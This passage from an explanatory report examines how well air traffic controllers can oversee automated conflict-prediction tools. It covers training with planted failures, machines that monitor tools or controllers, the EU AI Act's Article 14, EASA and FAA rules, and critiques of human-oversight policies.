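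This experiment avoids the circular reasoning that critics of the concept of complacency object to, because it measured checking directly and compared it with what full verification required. It is stronger evidence that training changes how much people check than that training prevents wrong decisions, because the group was so small that only a few people could make the mistake. The participants also had a diagnosis from the aid to verify. When a conflict-prediction tool misses a pair of aircraft, the controller has nothing to verify, so she would need to learn to search for conflicts among aircraft the tool has not marked.

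The two Australian experiments on highlighting suggest that practice could help here too, since participants coped much better with missed highlights if they encountered several failures. A controller whose tool fails once in 333 shifts will not get this practice at work. Four simulator sessions a year with two failures in each would give her eight examples instead of less than one.

Such training takes staff time, and nobody has established how long its effect lasts in controllers. Controllers may also learn to catch only the failures they have practised, so instructors would need to vary them. Instructors would also need to include cases in which the aid is right and the controller's first impression is wrong, or controllers might learn to distrust good advice. Still, this seems one of the more promising remedies, because it requires no new equipment in the control room and can prepare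 controllers for failures that don't trigger an alarm.

### Machines that watch the tools or the controller

A service could have a machine do some of the checking instead of making the controller check more. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, an article from the European Union's research information service, describes a project, AISA, that did this. Its software recorded facts about the traffic and the relations between them, and used these to test the output of other tools. For example, if a tool predicted a conflict between two aircraft, AISA could work out from the recorded facts that there was none.

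In simulations with air traffic controllers, AISA reacted to wrong outputs that the controllers sometimes missed, according to Tomislav Radisic of the University of Zagreb. Supervisors need this kind of help with silent failures. But Radisic coordinated the project, and the article gives no figures for how many errors AISA caught or how many false alarms it raised. AISA delivered its findings as recorded voice messages, which controllers generally disliked because they expect only pilots to talk to them. Some also found the information came too early.

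AWARE, a related European project, is part of research on machines that monitor the controller as well as the traffic. Such a machine might detect that a controller is drowsy or has overlooked a warning, and step in before harm results. So far, detecting these states works only moderately well.

Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, tested how accurately brain signals reveal low vigilance. In a laboratory, 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. By the ninth minute, their reactions had slowed significantly and a vigilance index based on their brain rhythms had fallen. The correlation between the index and reaction time was −0.24, so the index accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in each person's reaction times.

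Sebastiani and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from the Italian controllers. They left out the electrodes over the part of the brain that controls hand movements, so that using the mouse would not distort the result. The index distinguished high from low vigilance with up to 84 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had no independent measure of vigilance. They assumed that it was high in the first five minutes of the calibration session and low in the last five. The index may therefore reflect anything that changes over 15 minutes, including boredom or a looser electrode. The 84 per cent figure also assumes the most favourable cut-off between high and low, whereas a control room would have to choose its cut-off in advance.

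Even a perfect measure of vigilance would not show whether the controller has noticed a particular problem. In the Toulouse experiment by Borghini and colleagues, measures of workload, attention and vigilance did not differ significantly between working and faulty automation.

Eye movements are a more direct sign of whether a controller has noticed a warning, because if she never looks at it, she has probably missed it. Researchers have used gaze to recognise missed warnings, with an accuracy of 74 per cent across four types of detection. Whether that is good enough depends on how often controllers miss warnings and what the system does when it flags a miss.

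Suppose a controller receives 100 warnings in a shift and misses two, and a gaze monitor correctly classifies 74 per cent of missed warnings and 74 per cent of noticed ones. On average, the monitor will catch about 1.5 of the two missed warnings, but it will also flag about 25 of the 98 she noticed. Only about one flag in 18 will be right. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate here but useless, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a monitor's usefulness.

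If each flag only makes the warning flash again, 27 flags in a shift may be acceptable. The controller glances at the label, sees that she has dealt with it, and loses a few seconds. But if each flag switched the automation to another mode, the switches would disrupt her work needlessly about 25 times a shift. The CODA instructors suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller is overloaded or tired. If those alerts were wrong this often, the supervisor would soon stop taking them seriously, and controllers might reasonably resent being wrongly reported.

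A gaze monitor that detects missed warnings can't help with a silent failure, because there is no warning to miss. The Italian system's highlighting of neglected aircraft could help, because it depends on where the controller has not looked, regardless of what the conflict tool has predicted. But the highlighting would not reveal that a controller who looks at both aircraft in a crossing pair every 20 seconds has never compared their tracks.

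### What a better test would need

To test a remedy, experimenters could give two groups of working controllers the same silent failure, one group with the remedy and one without, and count how many in each group catch it in time. Each controller can have only one first failure, so the experiment needs many controllers. If half of them miss the failure without the remedy and a quarter miss it with the remedy, the experimenters would need about 58 controllers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large an improvement. The Italian experiment had 14 in total. Air traffic services are short of staff, which helps explain why nobody has run such an experiment on each remedy, but several services could share the cost of one.

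The table shows which step of an intervention each remedy is most likely to help.

| Remedy | Step it helps | Strength of evidence | Tested with working controllers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving whole flights to the machine | Choosing an action, by keeping skills in use | Fair for acceptance, little for catching failures | Yes |
| Less automation when vigilance falls | Noticing | Weak, because the brain score that improved also controlled the system | Yes |
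| Explicit rules for who holds a task | Judging what the machine is doing, and stopping it | Expert opinion on a design | Consulted in workshops |
| Awareness questions | Judging and choosing, once an alarm has sounded | Weak, with a smaller workload peak but no clear gain in safety | No |
| Optional checking tools | Judging whether a suspected conflict is real | Indirect, since people often check too little | No |
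| Training with real failures of the aid | Noticing and rejecting wrong advice | Fair for more checking, weak for fewer errors | No |
| A machine that checks the other tools | Noticing | Weak, with encouraging simulations but no published figures in the project summary | Yes |
| A machine that watches the controller | Noticing a missed warning or low vigilance | Fair for recognising some states, little for preventing harm | Yes, for brain signals |

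## What do regulators require of human oversight, and does it meet the problem?

Air traffic services are unlikely to pay for large experiments on human oversight unless a regulator requires them. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, but it does not require anyone to measure how many of the system's failures that person catches, or how quickly. Separate AI rules for European aviation are still at the proposal stage, and the United States relies mostly on general safety procedures.

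### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and puts its strictest duties on the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

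- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Other articles of the Act require the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and declare its accuracy. The Act does not require anyone to measure how well these people catch the system's errors.

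The duties on automation bias, interpretation and overriding concern the system's output. When a tool misses a conflict, the controller has no output to interpret or override, and a stop button doesn't help until she knows something is wrong. Only the duty to monitor for anomalies clearly covers a silent failure, and it sets no standard for how many anomalies she should be able to detect.

### Roads on the list, aircraft under their own law

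The high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act include safety components in road traffic management. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that detects a stopped car in a tunnel and closes the lane would probably qualify, but software that only forecasts next week's congestion probably would not.

The duties for these uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

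Civil aviation is not on the list of uses because it already has its own system for approving equipment, and the legislators did not want to interfere with it. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law to require those who write detailed aviation rules for AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. Article 14 therefore does not directly bind the maker of a conflict predictor for aircraft. European air traffic services must still assess the safety of changes to their people, procedures and equipment, whether or not the changes involve AI.

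### EASA's levels and its proposal

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting the rules for AI in aviation. It sorts AI systems into four levels according to the human's role, as summarised in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
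| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | A program that sorts old flight records |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A conflict-prediction tool, or one that recommends routes |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An assistant that resolves conflicts while a controller watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A program that separates aircraft with nobody watching |

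These levels describe who acts, not how hard a failure is to notice. In the Australian experiment with a single failure, people with only highlighting, a Level 1 tool, missed it far more often than people with an automatic resolver, which would be Level 2. If regulators asked for less evidence about human detection at Level 1, they might overlook one of the cases where detection matters most.

EASA asks for a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also wants users to have enough information to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that suits the situation. This allows the plain display that the experts in Toulouse preferred. Waller's presentation on the agency's plans, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, listed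 conflict detection and flow management among the uses of AI, so EASA has tools for both controllers and traffic managers in mind. The presentation also covered the risk that people lose their skills.

EASA published its proposal 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, published by 120magl, a site for drone operators, summarises the proposal, which covers Levels 1 and 2 but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. The proposal ranks hazards from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect, and would require more assurance where the risk is greater. The proposal's article on human-centred design covers explanations during operation, situation awareness shared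 by the person and the machine, changes in who does which task, and error management.

The consultation closed on 10 February 2026, and in September EASA still described the document as a proposal. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the framework into the existing rules for each part of aviation. It intends to amend the rules on air traffic services and controller licensing, among others. Its broader guidance is also unfinished. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that adds Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

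In its September paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role is realistic in abnormal operations, and whether their test evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. A good answer to either question would involve testing how controllers respond to a faulty tool. But the questions are only suggestions, and they set no minimum detection rate or time limit. The detailed specifications may eventually require more.

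EASA also says that some AI tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is fit to rely on, if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. This exemption is sensible as long as the verification is real, but reviewers tend to check a tool less when they usually find it right. The tool would then have neither qualification nor effective verification. Before granting the exemption, an authority could ask what share of deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch.

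### The American approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a plan to work within existing aviation safety processes and introduce AI gradually, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It distinguishes learned AI, which engineers can test before release because it stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which needs continual checks because it keeps changing. The roadmap advises against treating AI as if it were a person, because people remain responsible for what it does. It is a plan rather than a regulation, and it sets no test of whether a supervisor notices a failure.

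The FAA itself acquires and operates the tools that American controllers and traffic managers use, and these tools do not go through the same certification as equipment on board aircraft. The agency's safety management system requires staff to identify hazards and assess the risk before they make a change that could affect air traffic safety, and a separate office within the agency oversees this work. These procedures apply to all kinds of software.

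In April 2025, the White House budget office also told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor its performance, train its operators and provide for human oversight and intervention. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. SMART, the FAA's system for recommending routes, may not meet this definition, since controllers still separate the aircraft.

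### What a test would add

A service can formally comply with an oversight duty without knowing whether its staff can achieve the duty's purpose. The table shows the difference between formal compliance and effective oversight for a controller who uses a tool that predicts and resolves conflicts.

| Duty in Article 14 | Compliance on paper | A test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for anomalies | A lesson on the tool's known limits | Make the tool miss a conflict silently, and count the controllers who notice in time |
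| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning in the training course | Mix wrong recommendations with many right ones, and count how often controllers refuse each kind |
| Interpret the output | A display with explanations | Ask controllers which recommendations rest on an old height |
| Override the output | A reject button | Measure the time from the first sign of an error to a safe instruction |
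| Stop the system | A stop button | Switch the tool off in busy traffic, and see whether controllers keep the aircraft apart |

Article 14 does not require any of these tests, although a provider could use them as evidence. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closer. On automated decisions, EDPS (2025) warned that organisations and the people affected may wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly. A checklist from EDPS (2026) covers whether organisations have set performance indicators for oversight, such as an error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, and whether they report the results to management. An air traffic service could adopt the same indicators, although the checklist was not designed for traffic control.

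Override frequency alone is a poor measure of oversight. Suppose a tool recommends 100 routes, ten of them wrong, and two reviewers each refuse 14. One refuses all ten wrong routes and four good ones, while the other refuses 14 good routes and accepts every wrong one. Both accept 86 per cent of the recommendations, the same rate as the facilities around Atlanta that used SMART.

An error detection rate is more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in a year. The supervisor catches nine, a complaint reveals one more, and nobody discovers the other ten. Her recorded detection rate is 90 per cent, but her actual rate is 45 per cent. Testers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know the total.

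The required detection rate depends on the level of safety the service claims. If a tool fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the service aims for no more than one unnoticed failure in 100,000 hours, the supervisor must catch 99 per cent of the failures. If she catches half, unnoticed failures occur once in 2,000 hours, which is 50 times the intended limit.

Proving a rate that high would be difficult. If each controller in a trial faces one planted failure, for the first time, and all of them catch it, the service needs 29 controllers to be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is at least 90 per cent. It needs 299 to show a rate of at least 99 per cent, and it might have to repeat the trial after each major update to the tool. Several services together could test a modest claim, but a safety assessment that relies on near-perfect supervisors probably can't be verified.

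Stating a time budget would take much less work. In the earlier examples, the budget was 206 seconds for the head-on airliners and 16 seconds for the truck at the runway. A regulator could require services to calculate the budget for each serious failure and compare it with measured response times. In cases like the runway, the comparison might show that human supervision is not an adequate safeguard and that the service needs an automatic barrier or a different procedure.

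### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green argued in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to do what oversight policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt them. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit the proposal to public review.

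His first criticism is only partly true of traffic control, where supervisors in experiments caught many failures, though often late. His second seems to fit the debate about SMART, in which officials have answered safety concerns by saying that humans make the decisions.

In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even when the operator had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

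The accidents described earlier give this argument mixed support. The National Transportation Safety Board did not put most of the responsibility for the Potomac collision on the people in the tower, but it called their operations supervisor complacent on largely circular grounds. An employer or a court may have less time and expertise than the Board. If the law requires a trained person to oversee the system, either could treat that person's training on automation bias as evidence that the person was at fault for missing a failure.

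### Whether oversight can be specified and tested

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control and make scapegoats of the overseers. They respond by specifying the work in much more detail. They define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. To monitor a system, a person must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

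In a related account, which Faas and colleagues summarise, Sterz and others add that the supervisor must be in control of herself, for example not exhausted, and motivated to do the job properly. These conditions help to identify what went wrong when oversight fails. The controller at Überlingen, for example, lacked information about his own equipment.

The framework divides oversight into three layers and applies them to air traffic control in one of its worked examples. In the real-time layer, controllers and their supervisors watch the AI's outputs and can accept, change or reject them, ask someone else to verify them, or switch off a function. In the systemic layer, experienced controllers, engineers and developers look for patterns in recorded errors and correct the software. In the compliance layer, auditors and safety staff check that the organisation follows the rules and can suspend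 a system.

The example includes several risks that earlier sections described. The AI may receive wrong information, predict a flight path incorrectly, or resolve one conflict by creating another. It may lack information that the controller has, or disrupt the way colleagues divide their work. Oversight may also fail because the controllers have too much to do, or because it is unclear whether the controller or her supervisor is responsible.

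The systemic layer could catch an error that an individual controller cannot, such as the tailwind the predictor wrongly added in the jet-stream example. Gaube and colleagues suggest recording intermediate steps such as wind estimates, and an engineer who compared these records across many flights would probably find the fault. However, they expect trends to be reviewed weekly or monthly, which would be too late to catch the error on the first day of unusual wind.

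The example does not go far enough on measurement. It measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents, followed by late arrivals. It also includes logging AI errors that cause no incident, but it sets no time budget and no target for the share of errors that controllers should catch. A low number of incidents can't show that oversight works if the failures are silent, like those of the Metro's Rosslyn circuit. Gaube and colleagues also write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, except when a whole system is lost. But a controller also can't oversee a failure that gives her no sign while all her equipment appears to be working.

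The framework shows that oversight can be specified, but not yet that it works. It was tried by filling in a template for four fields, including hiring and medicine, and was not tested in a control room. The exercise did reveal potential problems, such as two people in the hiring example who might each leave a decision to the other. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to turn legal requirements for oversight into testable criteria.

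Like the defenders of oversight, Green wants evidence that it works. Without that evidence, he would not let the agency use a human check to justify using the algorithm, while Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is impossible. For traffic control, the answer should depend on how well the tool performs without the person's help. As the earlier calculation showed, a reliable enough aid can be safer than an unaided controller even if nobody catches its errors. A regulator could reasonably approve such an aid, provided the service does not count the supervisor as a safeguard in its safety assessment or blame her for failures she had no realistic chance of catching.
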